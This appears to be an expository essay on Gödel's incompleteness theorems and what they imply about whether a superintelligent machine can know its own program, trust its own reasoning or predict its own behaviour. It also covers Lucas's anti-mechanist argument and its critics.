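# Superintelligent Machines as Formal Systems: What Incompleteness Does and Does Not Say About Their Self-Understanding

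## Formal systems, incompleteness and what self-understanding could mean

In June 1972, at a meeting devoted to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked whether there is anything paradoxical in the idea of a machine that knows its own program completely. Hao Wang, a logician who often discussed the mind with Gödel, recorded the question in *On physicalism and algorithmism* (1993). Leon Horsten's *Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (2005), a paper on what it means to be able to prove something, opens with it.

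In 1931 Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems. The first shows that no consistent system of axioms and rules that contains elementary arithmetic can settle every arithmetical question. The second shows that no such system can prove its own consistency. A computer program that draws conclusions by fixed rules looks much like such a system. If a machine mind is one, it may be unable to establish some facts about itself, however intelligent it is. Whether that follows, and for which facts, depends on the exact content of the theorems and on how we define a machine's self-understanding.

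### Formal systems

A formal system is a precisely specified language with axioms and rules of inference, such that a program can list every theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* requires that an algorithm can decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules, which means an algorithm can also decide whether a finite sequence of formulas is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms govern zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication, and include an induction axiom for every property its language can express. There are therefore infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine.

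A program can check whether a sequence of formulas is a proof, so it can list every theorem of a formal system by running through all finite sequences and printing the last line of each proof. A set that a program can list in this way is called recursively enumerable. The list does not always show whether a particular sentence is a theorem, because a sentence that has not yet appeared may appear later or never. A set is decidable when a program can answer yes or no for every candidate, and the theorems of a consistent system that contains even quite weak arithmetic do not form a decidable set. This gap between listing and deciding is, at its most abstract, the essence of the first incompleteness theorem.

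Gödel's original proof covered a variant of the system in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and certain extensions of it. A general theorem needed an exact definition of "mechanical", which Alan Turing supplied in 1936 with his abstract computing machines. *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020) reports that Gödel thought the theorems most satisfactory when Turing machines define what counts as formal. On the modern definition, a formal system is something whose theorems a machine can print, which is why results about axioms bear on machines.

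A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if it proves only truths. Every sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may still prove falsehoods. An example is PA*, which is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", written as a sentence about numbers in a way explained below. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the natural numbers and so do not lead to a contradiction. The added axiom is therefore false, which makes PA* unsound. PA* is nevertheless consistent. If the added axiom led to a contradiction, Peano arithmetic could refute it and would thereby prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. A machine that printed the theorems of PA* would never contradict itself, but it would print a false statement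 about arithmetic.

### Sentences as numbers

Sentences in the language of arithmetic are only about numbers, so for a system to prove anything about its own proofs, its sentences must be coded as numbers. Gödel showed how to do this. We assign each symbol a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=", and use these numbers as exponents of successive primes. The string "0=0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since a number factorises into primes in only one way, we can recover the string from 90. Proofs are finite sequences of formulas, so they can be coded as numbers too. We write ⌜A⌝ for the code number of the sentence A.

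Once formulas and proofs are coded as numbers, facts about proofs become facts about numbers. "x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" becomes an arithmetical relation that a program can check, and even weak arithmetic proves every true instance of such a relation and refutes every false one. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of this relation gives the provability predicate, Prov(y). Whenever a system F proves A, F also proves Prov(⌜A⌝), because some number codes the proof and F can check it. But when F does not prove A, it does not necessarily prove ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), because checking numbers one at a time never rules out all of them.

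What remains is self-reference, which comes from the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that F proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

Let d(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and replacing its variable with the numeral for n. A program can compute this function, so F can represent it. Let B(x) be the formula A(d(x)), let b be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(b). Written out, D is A(d(b)), and d(b) is by definition the code of B(b), which is D. Logicians often describe D as saying of itself that it has the property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution with this description, since the lemma shows that two sentences are provably equivalent, not that they mean the same thing.

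### The first theorem

Apply the lemma to the formula "not provable". The result is the Gödel sentence G of the system F, for which F proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

If F proved G, it would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝), because F proves Prov(⌜A⌝) for every theorem A. By the equivalence, F would then prove ¬G as well and be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G. This half of the theorem assumes only that F is consistent. It also shows that G is true if F is consistent, because G is true exactly when F does not prove it.

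Suppose instead that F proved ¬G. By the equivalence F would then prove that some number codes a proof of G. If F is consistent, no number does, and F can verify this for 0, for 1, for 2 and for every further number taken singly. So F would prove that there is a number of a certain kind while refuting each candidate. That is peculiar, but it is not a contradiction, and consistency alone does not exclude it. Gödel therefore assumed a stronger property, ω-consistency, which does. (A weaker assumption suffices: that F proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property".)

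PA* shows that the extra assumption is needed. One of its theorems is that Peano arithmetic, and therefore PA* too, contains a proof of 0=1. Everything follows from a contradiction, so PA* also proves that its own Gödel sentence is provable in PA*. Because that sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability in PA*, PA* proves the sentence's negation, even though PA* is consistent and the sentence is true.

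J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence. A sentence has Rosser's property when it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R that F proves equivalent to the claim that R lacks this property. Suppose F is consistent. If F proves R, by a proof with code m, then no number below m codes a proof of ¬R, and F can prove this by checking each one. So F proves that R has Rosser's property, and therefore proves ¬R, which is a contradiction. If F instead proves ¬R, by a proof with code m, then F can prove in the same way that no number up to m codes a proof of R. Any proof of R would then have a larger code than a proof of ¬R, so F proves that R lacks the property, and therefore proves R, which is again a contradiction. Consistency alone is therefore enough to show that F neither proves nor refutes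 R.

### The second theorem

Gödel announced the first incompleteness theorem during a discussion at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. Von Neumann was in the audience, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel about what he called a remarkable corollary, that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

Let Con(F) be the sentence ¬Prov(⌜0=1⌝), which expresses in arithmetic that F is consistent. The argument that a consistent F does not prove G is itself an elementary piece of reasoning about numbers, and a system with slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem requires can carry it out. Such a system proves that if it is consistent, then it does not prove G. It also proves that G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Putting the two together, F proves

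Con(F) → G.

So if F proved Con(F), it would also prove G, which a consistent F does not. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, identifies formalising the earlier proof inside the system as the essential step.

The hard part is showing that F can carry out the formalisation. It is enough for the provability predicate to meet three conditions, in the form Martin Löb gave them in 1955. First, whenever F proves A, it proves Prov(⌜A⌝). Second, F proves that if A is provable, so is Prov(⌜A⌝). Third, F proves that if an implication and its antecedent are provable, so is the consequent. The ordinary provability predicate for Peano arithmetic meets all three. Rosser's predicate does not, although in a consistent system it holds of exactly the same sentences. If Rosser's predicate is used to express consistency, F can prove its own "consistency". F has a proof of 0≠1 with some definite code number,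 and it can check that no smaller number codes a proof of 0=1, so it can prove that 0=1 lacks Rosser's property. Unlike the first theorem, the second therefore depends on how the claim of consistency is formulated.

If a formal system F is consistent and meets Löb's conditions, it cannot prove of any sentence that the sentence is unprovable in F. For a machine's knowledge of itself, this corollary is more striking than the second incompleteness theorem from which it follows. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, and F can prove this fact about itself. So if F proved that it does not prove some sentence, it would also prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. F can still prove, of each sentence it proves, that the sentence is a theorem. A proof in F of F's own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system also proves its own consistency.

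### Truth, and what a stronger system can prove

The language of F can define provability in F, but by Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem it cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose it had a formula Tr(x) for which F proved Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬Tr(x), would give a sentence L for which F proves L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). F would then prove L ↔ ¬L, a contradiction. A definition of truth for a language therefore has to come from a richer language. Gödel found this result first, while trying to prove the consistency of analysis from that of arithmetic. A weak form of incompleteness follows quickly: arithmetic can define the set of provable sentences but not the set of true ones, so the two sets differ, and if everything provable is true, some truth is unprovable. This argument gives no example of such a truth. Because many philosophers around him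 in Vienna distrusted the notion of truth, Gödel reworked the proof to avoid it.

These theorems concern what a particular system proves, and none of them shows that some truth is absolutely unprovable. A sentence that one system neither proves nor refutes may be a theorem of another, trivially so if the other system adds it as an axiom. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a less trivial example. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, proves it by constructing the natural numbers as a set and showing that the Peano axioms hold there. Gerhard Gentzen gave a different proof in 1936, using induction along the ordinals, numbers that continue the count past all the finite ones, up to an ordinal called ε₀. By the second theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that principle of induction.

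If a system F₂ proves that F₁ is consistent, and both satisfy the conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, then F₁ cannot prove that F₂ is consistent unless F₁ is itself inconsistent. For example, set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Assuming both are consistent, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that set theory is consistent, and neither can set theory. Adding axioms to set theory gives a stronger system, but that system cannot prove its own consistency either, as long as it is consistent and a program can still list its theorems.

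Some formal systems avoid incompleteness because they are too weak or because they describe something other than the natural numbers. The theory of the natural numbers with addition alone is complete and decidable, and so is Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. The incompleteness theorems apply once a system can express and prove elementary facts about adding and multiplying natural numbers. A machine that can do ordinary mathematics easily meets this condition.

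### Superintelligent machines and three kinds of self-understanding

The statistician I. J. Good, who later replied to J. R. Lucas's use of Gödel's theorem against mechanism, gave the classic definition of a machine more capable than any human. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. From here on, "superintelligent machine" means one that fits Good's description.

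Both definitions use human performance as the measure, and neither refers to arithmetic or proof. Intelligence plays no part in Gödel's theorems, which hold for every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, from very weak ones to set theory and beyond. Even a machine more intelligent than its makers falls outside their scope only if it is not, in the relevant respect, a formal system.

Neither definition requires the machine to understand itself, but Good's argument relies on some such ability in two places. First, designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. A machine that improves on its own design presumably needs to know what that design is and have some reason to rely on what it builds. Second, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention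 that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Such advice is worth little unless the machine can predict its own behavior.

*The Code of Mathematics* (2018) quotes Gödel on the possibility that the human mind is equivalent to a finite machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning". This phrase could describe several different failures. A machine might not know its own program, might be unable to establish that its reasoning is reliable, or might be unable to predict its own behaviour, and each of these involves different mathematics.

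To know its program, a machine must have a correct description of the rules it operates by and know that the description is of itself. Gödel asked about this kind of self-knowledge in 1972. For an idealised machine whose knowledge is a recursively enumerable set of sentences, it means knowing which program lists that set.

Trust in its own reasoning is a matter of whether the conclusions are true. Tarski's theorem prevents a system from expressing this in its own language as one sentence, "everything I prove is true". It can be expressed piecemeal, by the reflection principle, the schema

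Prov(⌜A⌝) → A

with one instance for each sentence A. Taking 0=1 for A gives the consistency of the system, so a consistent system cannot prove all the instances, and Löb's theorem determines which ones it can. People seem to be in a different position. As Horsten observes, it belongs to the informal concept of proof that whatever one has proved is true, and anyone who has the concept can recognise as much.

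A machine can know its own program without trusting its results. PA* has a short, explicit set of axioms, so a program that lists its theorems is easy to write, yet PA* proves its own inconsistency. PA* also proves falsehoods, but a machine need not be defective in this way to know its program and lack trust in its results. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a machine whose knowledge is all true and which knows exactly which program it is, but which, in exchange, does not know that its knowledge is true.

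A machine that can read its own source code may still be unable to predict its own behaviour without running the code. Someone who writes a chess program can read every line of it and still have to run it to learn which move it will choose in a given position. Turing's result on the halting problem shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which rules out a general method for predicting what programs will do without error.

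## How a machine is read as a formal system

Gödel's theorems are about formal systems, so anyone who applies them to a machine, a device that runs a program, must first specify which formal system corresponds to it. The usual translation considers only what the machine asserts, not how it works. In *Mechanism, I*, Koellner takes mechanism about the mind in this sense, as the claim that the mathematical outputs of an idealised mind coincide with those of an idealised machine. He adds that this is not an adequate analysis of what it means to mechanise a mind. Stanisław Krajewski, in an essay in Studia Semiotyczne's *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), arrives at a still weaker thesis, which covers only the results a mind reaches in the arithmetic of the natural numbers.

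### From a program to a set of axioms

Suppose a machine runs forever on a fixed program and sometimes asserts a sentence of arithmetic, say by printing it on a tape reserved for assertions. Let S be the set of all sentences it ever prints there. Anyone who has the program can run a copy and list the sentences as they appear, so S is recursively enumerable.

S may not yet be a set of axioms, because a program must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom, and so far we can only list S. William Craig showed in 1953 how to replace such a list with axioms that a program can recognize. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σₙ-definable theories* (Chao and Seraji, 2016) gives a version in which we replace each sentence φ that the machine prints at step k with "φ and k = k". Since k = k is always true, the new sentence has the same consequences as φ, but it also records when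 φ appeared. To decide whether a sentence is one of the new axioms, we check that it has the form "φ and k = k", run the machine for k steps, and see whether it prints φ at step k.

Finally, we add the rules of logic. Let T be the formal system with these axioms, so its theorems are all the sentences that follow from S. If T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it does not prove its own Gödel sentence. Every member of S is a theorem of T, so the machine never asserts that sentence either. By the second incompleteness theorem, the machine also never asserts that T is consistent, at least when that claim is written in the standard way.

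This works even if the machine doesn't reason from axioms. A neural network that printed sentences of arithmetic by some process nobody understood would also have a system T, and its designers might know nothing about T's axioms beyond the recipe just given.

### Lucas's claim about machines

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, made a stronger claim, that it is of the essence of a machine to be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". He based his argument that minds are not machines on this claim. A machine has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation. Lucas writes the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. A run of the machine then becomes a proof, written as a sequence of formulas, and the sentences the machine can "produce as being true" become the theorems.

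Some machines are built to derive theorems, but most programs do something else. A typical step copies a number from one memory cell to another, and the contents of memory need not be sentences. We can still treat each complete state of the memory as a formula and the step to the next state as a rule, but the "theorems" of that system are the states the machine passes through, which are not statements about numbers. To get a system of arithmetic out of a machine, someone has to decide which of its outputs count as assertions, because the wiring does not determine this.

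Lucas's own discussion contains a counterexample to his claim that every machine is an instance of a formal system. He considers a machine with a stop-rule that, whenever the machine has proved both p and not-p, rejects the one with the longer proof. He objects that such a system "will have ceased to be a formal logical system". But comparing the lengths of two proofs and deleting one is a mechanical procedure. If Lucas is right about the stop-rule, some machines are not instances of formal systems in his sense.

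In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Hazen (2006) bases a similar objection on how mathematicians publish. He imagines a Turing machine that prints, in the right order, everything human mathematicians would publish if they could go on forever. Journals contain retractions as well as theorems, so the printout is not a list of the theorems of a theory, and there may be no formal system whose theorems are the results that last. Hazen argues that a mechanist must accept that the machine exists, but need not accept that it enumerates the theorems of any theory.

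### What the translation needs

Arnon Avron, in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020), states as a principle that purely mathematical theorems cannot by themselves decide a question that is not purely mathematical. Any conclusion about a machine also depends on assumptions about it. The translation above makes six assumptions: the program is fixed, its input is computable, the machine never withdraws an assertion, it asserts enough arithmetic, its assertions are closed under logic, and they are consistent.

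Savelyev (2020) points out in *Incompleteness for Stably Sound Turing Machines* that a machine with a fixed program can still learn, and that its initial algorithm determines how. A machine that rewrites its own code by following that code still counts as having one program. The same is true if engineers intervene a finite number of times, since we could write those interventions into the program in advance. The sentences the machine asserts over its whole history may fail to be recursively enumerable only if outsiders keep changing it forever in a way no program reproduces. In that case, the theorems apply to each version of the machine but not to the series of versions.

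Input works in much the same way. We can add a finite conversation to the program, along with any endless input that a program can generate. We can't add an endless input that no program can generate. If some physical source emitted, for each program in turn, whether that program ever halts, a machine that copied down the answers would correctly answer a question no program can decide. Nobody knows of such a source. Hazen makes a more modest point about input. Mathematics has often taken its problems from physics, so to identify the machine that simulates human mathematics, we might need to know every physical phenomenon that could ever inspire a mathematician.

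A machine that makes random choices can still be read as a formal system. Lucas considers everything the machine could assert under some series of choices, and a program can list this set by following all the choices in parallel. He has to require, however, that the machine choose only among operations that lead to no inconsistency. Otherwise, a machine could toss a coin and assert A on heads and not-A on tails. Each run might be consistent, but the set of possible assertions would contain both A and not-A.

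The incompleteness theorems do not apply to a chess program, which produces no statements about arithmetic, or to a machine confined to a theory as weak as that of addition alone. Logicians have also constructed systems that prove their own consistency, relative to a particular form of deduction, by leaving out the axiom that any two numbers have a product, but a superintelligent machine's theory would presumably include that axiom.

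Closure under logic matters much more for a machine that makes mistakes than for one that asserts only truths. Whatever follows from truths is true, so if the machine asserts only truths, T is sound and therefore consistent, and the machine does not assert T's Gödel sentence whether or not it draws all the consequences of its assertions. For example, suppose a machine that makes mistakes asserts every sentence beginning with an even number of negation signs, counting zero as even. It asserts exactly one of any sentence and its negation, so it never explicitly contradicts itself and leaves no question open. It asserts all the axioms of Peano arithmetic in their usual form, because none of them begins with a negation sign, but for the same reason it also asserts that 0=1. Its assertions taken together are therefore inconsistent, but because it never draws their consequences, the incompleteness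 theorem puts no limit on it.

An inconsistent set of assertions generates a system T that proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas reports that Hilary Putnam suggested to him in conversation that humans might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that people treat a contradiction as a mistake and correct it, whereas an inconsistent system would affirm anything. He added that a fallible machine which corrects itself "would still be subject to Gödel's results". But a machine that corrects itself must retract an assertion, which breaks the one condition not yet discussed.

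### Machines that withdraw assertions

The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts an unproved statement such as Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom and drops it if it leads to a contradiction. Lucas replied that the machine must adopt and drop axioms by definite rules, so Gödel's method works on it as on any other machine. In a footnote, he says that for the method to apply, it is sufficient that the added axioms form a recursively enumerable set. Definite rules do not guarantee this if the machine can drop axioms it has adopted.

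A universal sentence has the form "all numbers have property P", where a program can check P for any given number. Goldbach's conjecture is one (every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes), and so is the statement that a formal system is consistent (no number codes a proof of 0=1). Suppose a machine works through all universal sentences and asserts each one when it first reaches it. It then tests the sentence on 0, 1, 2 and so on, sharing its time among all the sentences so that every test makes progress. If it finds a counterexample, it withdraws the sentence for good.

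If a universal sentence is false, the machine finds a counterexample after finitely many steps and withdraws the sentence. True universal sentences have no counterexamples, so the ones that the machine asserts and never withdraws are exactly the true ones. They include the consistency of Peano arithmetic, of set theory (if it is consistent), and of every other consistent formal system.

No program can list exactly the true universal sentences. "Program p never halts" is a universal sentence, because it means that for every n, p has not halted by step n, and we can check each case. If a program listed exactly the true universal sentences, we could settle whether p halts by running p alongside the list, because either p halts or the sentence that it never halts eventually appears. Turing's result on the halting problem rules this out. The set is therefore not recursively enumerable, so Craig's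 trick does not apply, and no formal system has exactly these sentences as its universal theorems.

The machine has no general way to determine when it has settled on its final answer. It cannot distinguish a false sentence from a true one until a counterexample turns up. It could confirm some true sentences by finding proofs. But if it could eventually and correctly announce, for every true universal sentence, that the sentence will stand, a program could list the true universal sentences by collecting the announcements, which is impossible. So for some true sentences no reliable announcement ever comes, although the machine has been right about them from the start.

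In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) worked out which sets this method can decide. He let a decision procedure change its answer any finite number of times. Only the last answer counts, and there is no way to tell which answer is the last. He described the sets that such a procedure can decide as decidable by "empirical" means. They are exactly the sets for which we can express both membership and non-membership in the form "there is an a such that for all b", followed by a checkable relation. If the number of changes has a fixed limit, the procedure can decide only the sets we can build from recursively enumerable sets with "and", "or" and "not". E. Mark Gold's *Limiting Recursion*, in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, developed the same idea. Putnam (1961), a New York University report with almost the same title, dates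 from the year of Lucas's article.

Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories*, applied trial and error to whole theories. In an experimental logic, a program decides, for each time, whether the machine accepts a given configuration, such as a proof or a piece of evidence, as justifying a given formula. As Godziszewski explains in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, a formula is recurring if the machine accepts it infinitely often, and stable if from some time on the machine always accepts it on the same justification. The logic is convergent if every recurring formula is stable. The theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly Putnam's trial-and-error sets. Hájek (1977), in *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories*, describes these logics as models of human reasoning in which axioms come and go but the events that change them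 are mechanical, so they give a mathematical theory of Hazen's machine.

Jeroslow proved an incompleteness theorem for convergent experimental logics. If such a logic is consistent, contains Peano arithmetic and is closed under logic, there is a true universal sentence it never settles on. The argument is easiest to follow for a machine that settles only on truths. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "there is a time after which the machine never accepts D". If the machine settled on D, D would be true, and so the machine would not settle on it. The machine therefore does not settle on D. Since a convergent machine settles on any sentence it accepts again and again, it must at some point stop accepting D, so D is true. This means that for some particular time t, the sentence "after t the machine never accepts D" is true. That sentence is universal, and the machine does not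 settle on it, because D follows from it in one step of logic and the machine would then settle on D too.

This result does not apply to the machine that collects the true universal sentences, because that machine does not draw all their consequences. If it did, it would no longer settle. Suppose every program in an infinite series halts, and consider the false sentence "at least one of them never halts". The machine accepts the sentence because the first program is still running. When that program stops, the machine withdraws the sentence, then accepts it again because the second program is still running, and so on without end. Godziszewski concludes more generally that no convergent machine settles on the set of all sentences that follow from Peano arithmetic together with all true universal sentences. Chao and Seraji add that this theory, which no program can list, does not prove its own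 consistency either.

A different trial-and-error machine can settle on the statement that it is consistent. Chao and Seraji cite Jeroslow's example of a consistent extension of Peano arithmetic that proves its own standard consistency statement, and they describe a construction with the same effect. It starts with Peano arithmetic and goes through all formulas in order, adding each one if it is consistent with what is already there and adding its negation otherwise. The first formula on the list is "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Arithmetic can prove that the later additions preserve consistency, so the finished theory proves that it is consistent. A machine can carry this out by treating each formula as acceptable until it derives a contradiction. The second incompleteness theorem does not apply because "provable" no longer means that some number has a checkable property, so Löb's conditions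 can fail.

This machine's theory settles every question. By Jeroslow's theorem, it must miss some true universal sentence, so it contains the negation of that sentence, a false claim that a counterexample exists. Chao and Seraji also prove a limit for machines without this defect. If a trial-and-error theory contains Peano arithmetic and never proves a false sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property", it cannot prove this about itself. Kaså's *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (2017) examines what such theories imply for mechanism and for a reasoner's knowledge of its own consistency.

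Savelyev calls a machine "stably sound" if everything it asserts and never retracts is true. Such a machine can solve the halting problem in the long run, as the example above does, but he proves that it cannot settle on all the truths of arithmetic. The language of arithmetic can define the set of sentences that a given program asserts and never retracts, but by Tarski's theorem it cannot define the set of arithmetical truths, so the two sets must differ.

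### Fallible beliefs on exact hardware

Before Lucas wrote, Turing had observed in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems come close to stating this, but that they imply nothing about how much intelligence a machine may show if it is not expected to be infallible. In the halting problem, for example, a machine that must never be wrong about whether a program halts will leave some cases unanswered, while one that runs each program for a million steps and then guesses will answer every case and may seldom be wrong.

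The incompleteness theorems still apply to a machine whose mistakes never contradict each other, such as one that prints the theorems of PA*. Turing's point holds fully for a machine whose mistakes contradict each other or that retracts them.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which are mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion. A machine makes an error of conclusion when it works perfectly but prints a false statement, for instance because it generalised from too few cases. Douglas Hofstadter made the same distinction central to his reply to Lucas in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he argued that a person's neurons may follow exact laws while the person believes something false. Daniel Dennett's example in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) is a chess program, which follows its algorithm exactly, though the algorithm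 is for playing legal and fairly good chess and doesn't guarantee a win.

Each machine therefore has at least two formal systems associated with it. The first describes the hardware. Its axioms give the program and the initial state of the memory, and its theorems include truths such as "after 500 steps the machine prints '2+2=5'". The second is the system T that we get by treating the machine's output, such as "2+2=5", as assertions. The first system is sound if it describes the machine correctly, even if what the machine prints is false. Its Gödel sentence does not limit what the machine can assert, because a machine can print sentences that the system describing it does not prove, and even a one-line program could print that Gödel sentence.

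T still exists despite this distinction. If the machine never withdraws an assertion, its assertions are recursively enumerable, and Craig's trick supplies axioms for them no matter how many levels lie between the circuits and the beliefs. But because the levels differ, exact hardware gives no reason to expect T to be sound, or even consistent. If T is inconsistent, the incompleteness theorems imply nothing about the machine.

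### A language model with a proof checker

Some systems now use a language model to propose proofs and a separate program to check them. The checker is often Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Lean has a small kernel that accepts a proof only if every step obeys fixed rules. One such system is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025. It generates candidate answers to a problem and searches for a Lean proof or disproof of each. It solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

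The model's output on its own is a poor candidate for a formal system of the relevant kind. It is meant to include wrong answers along with right ones. If the model samples its words at random and gives every continuation some chance, however small, it can output any sentence of arithmetic and also that sentence's negation. A program can list all these possible outputs, but the resulting system T proves every sentence of arithmetic.

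Every sentence that the proof checker Lean has accepted as proved is a theorem of Lean's logic, which has a definite set of axioms and rules and is far stronger than Peano arithmetic. The checker does not withdraw a theorem after accepting it. If the logic is consistent and the kernel implements it correctly, both incompleteness theorems apply. A model attached to the checker affects which theorems the system finds and how soon, but the axioms and rules determine which ones it can find at all. Without further axioms, even a superintelligent model would never get the checker to accept a proof of the logic's consistency.

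A more general assistant that uses Lean as a tool may also endorse claims that no checker has accepted. It might state in English that Lean's logic is consistent, that a Lean formula correctly expresses a user's problem, or that a conjecture is probably true because a long search has found no counterexample. If it never retracts such claims, its endorsements in arithmetic are recursively enumerable and have a system T, though nothing ensures that T is consistent. If it revises them in light of new evidence, what it endorses in the long run may be a trial-and-error set that no such system axiomatizes. Gödel's theorems certainly apply to the checked claims, but they apply to the unchecked ones only as far as the assistant holds those to the checker's standard.

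## The argument that a mind can outdo any formal machine

A consistent machine with enough arithmetic never asserts the Gödel sentence of its own system, yet people who follow Gödel's proof seem able to see that the sentence is true. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. His argument runs as follows:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system, whose theorems are the sentences the machine can produce as true.
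2. If the system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it does not prove its Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce that sentence as true.
3. A mind can see that the sentence is true.
4. An adequate model of the mind must be able to do everything a mind can do.
5. Therefore no such machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first specifies a machine, and Lucas then looks for something a mind can do that this machine cannot. If the mechanist adds the missing Gödel sentence, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. I. J. Good's reply to Lucas concerns how far this adding can go. Turing had objected in 1950 that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing all machines at once. Lucas answers that he does not need to outdo them all at once, because the mechanist has to claim that some single machine matches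 the mind.

### What people can prove about the sentence

Premise 1 is already doubtful, since some machines withdraw what they assert, but premise 3, that a mind can see that the sentence is true, has drawn the most criticism. Hilary Putnam made the main objection in *Minds and Machines* (1960), against an earlier argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if F is consistent. F proves this too, as the theorem Con(F) → G, which leads to the second incompleteness theorem. So a person who has followed the proof has not yet proved anything that the machine cannot prove.

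To outdo the machine, the person must know that F is consistent. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) notes that F proves G and Con(F) are equivalent, so seeing that G is true is exactly as hard as seeing that F is consistent. This is easy enough for Peano arithmetic, but for an arbitrary machine it can be as hard as any open problem in mathematics.

Koellner (2018) gives an example in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Let R be the Riemann hypothesis, which Georg Kreisel showed can be stated as a universal sentence. Suppose a machine's system is Peano arithmetic with R as an extra axiom. If R is false, there is a counterexample that Peano arithmetic can verify, so the system is inconsistent. Conversely, if the system is inconsistent, Peano arithmetic refutes R, and since Peano arithmetic proves only truths, R is false. The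 system is therefore consistent exactly when R is true, and nobody knows whether R is true.

Lucas could reply that he means what an idealised mind could find out in principle. But the example works for any universal sentence, so a mind that could tell whether any given formal system is consistent could also tell whether any given universal sentence is true, which no program can do. If we credit minds with this ability, we are assuming that they surpass machines, not deriving it from Gödel's theorem.

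Lucas also cannot simply answer every machine with its Gödel sentence. Cheng discusses Krajewski's result that if a mechanical method answers each consistent machine with a sentence the machine does not print, the method's answers are inconsistent when taken together. A program can list all the answers the method ever gives, so some machine prints exactly that list. If the list were consistent, the method would answer this machine with a sentence that is not on the list, but the list contains every answer the method gives. Anyone who asserted all these answers would therefore be inconsistent. Lucas has to keep silent when the machine is inconsistent, and no program can sort the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones.

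Lucas saw that his argument needs the machine to be consistent. He writes that at best we can say the machine is consistent "provided we are", and he argues that a mind, unlike a machine, may properly assert its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of consistency inside the system, but not informal arguments from outside it. Lucas argues that people correct their contradictions and do not affirm just anything. He also argues that we have to assume we are consistent if thought is to be possible at all.

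These are good reasons to keep reasoning, but they don't show that we are consistent. Someone with an undiscovered contradiction among their beliefs could give the same reasons. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in ordinary thought but turned out to be inconsistent. A self-correcting machine also withdraws contradictions, but its beliefs at any given time may well be inconsistent.

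Even if I know that I am consistent, I can conclude that the machine is consistent only if I know that it matches me. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that a mechanist can hold that some machine matches me and that nobody can tell which one.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems. He argued that nobody can set up a formal system F, perceive with mathematical certainty that all its axioms and rules are correct, and also believe that it contains all of their mathematics. Let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that an idealised human mind could prove, and assume that all of them are true. If someone perceives that F is correct, they also perceive that it is consistent, so K contains the sentence stating F's consistency, which F does not prove.

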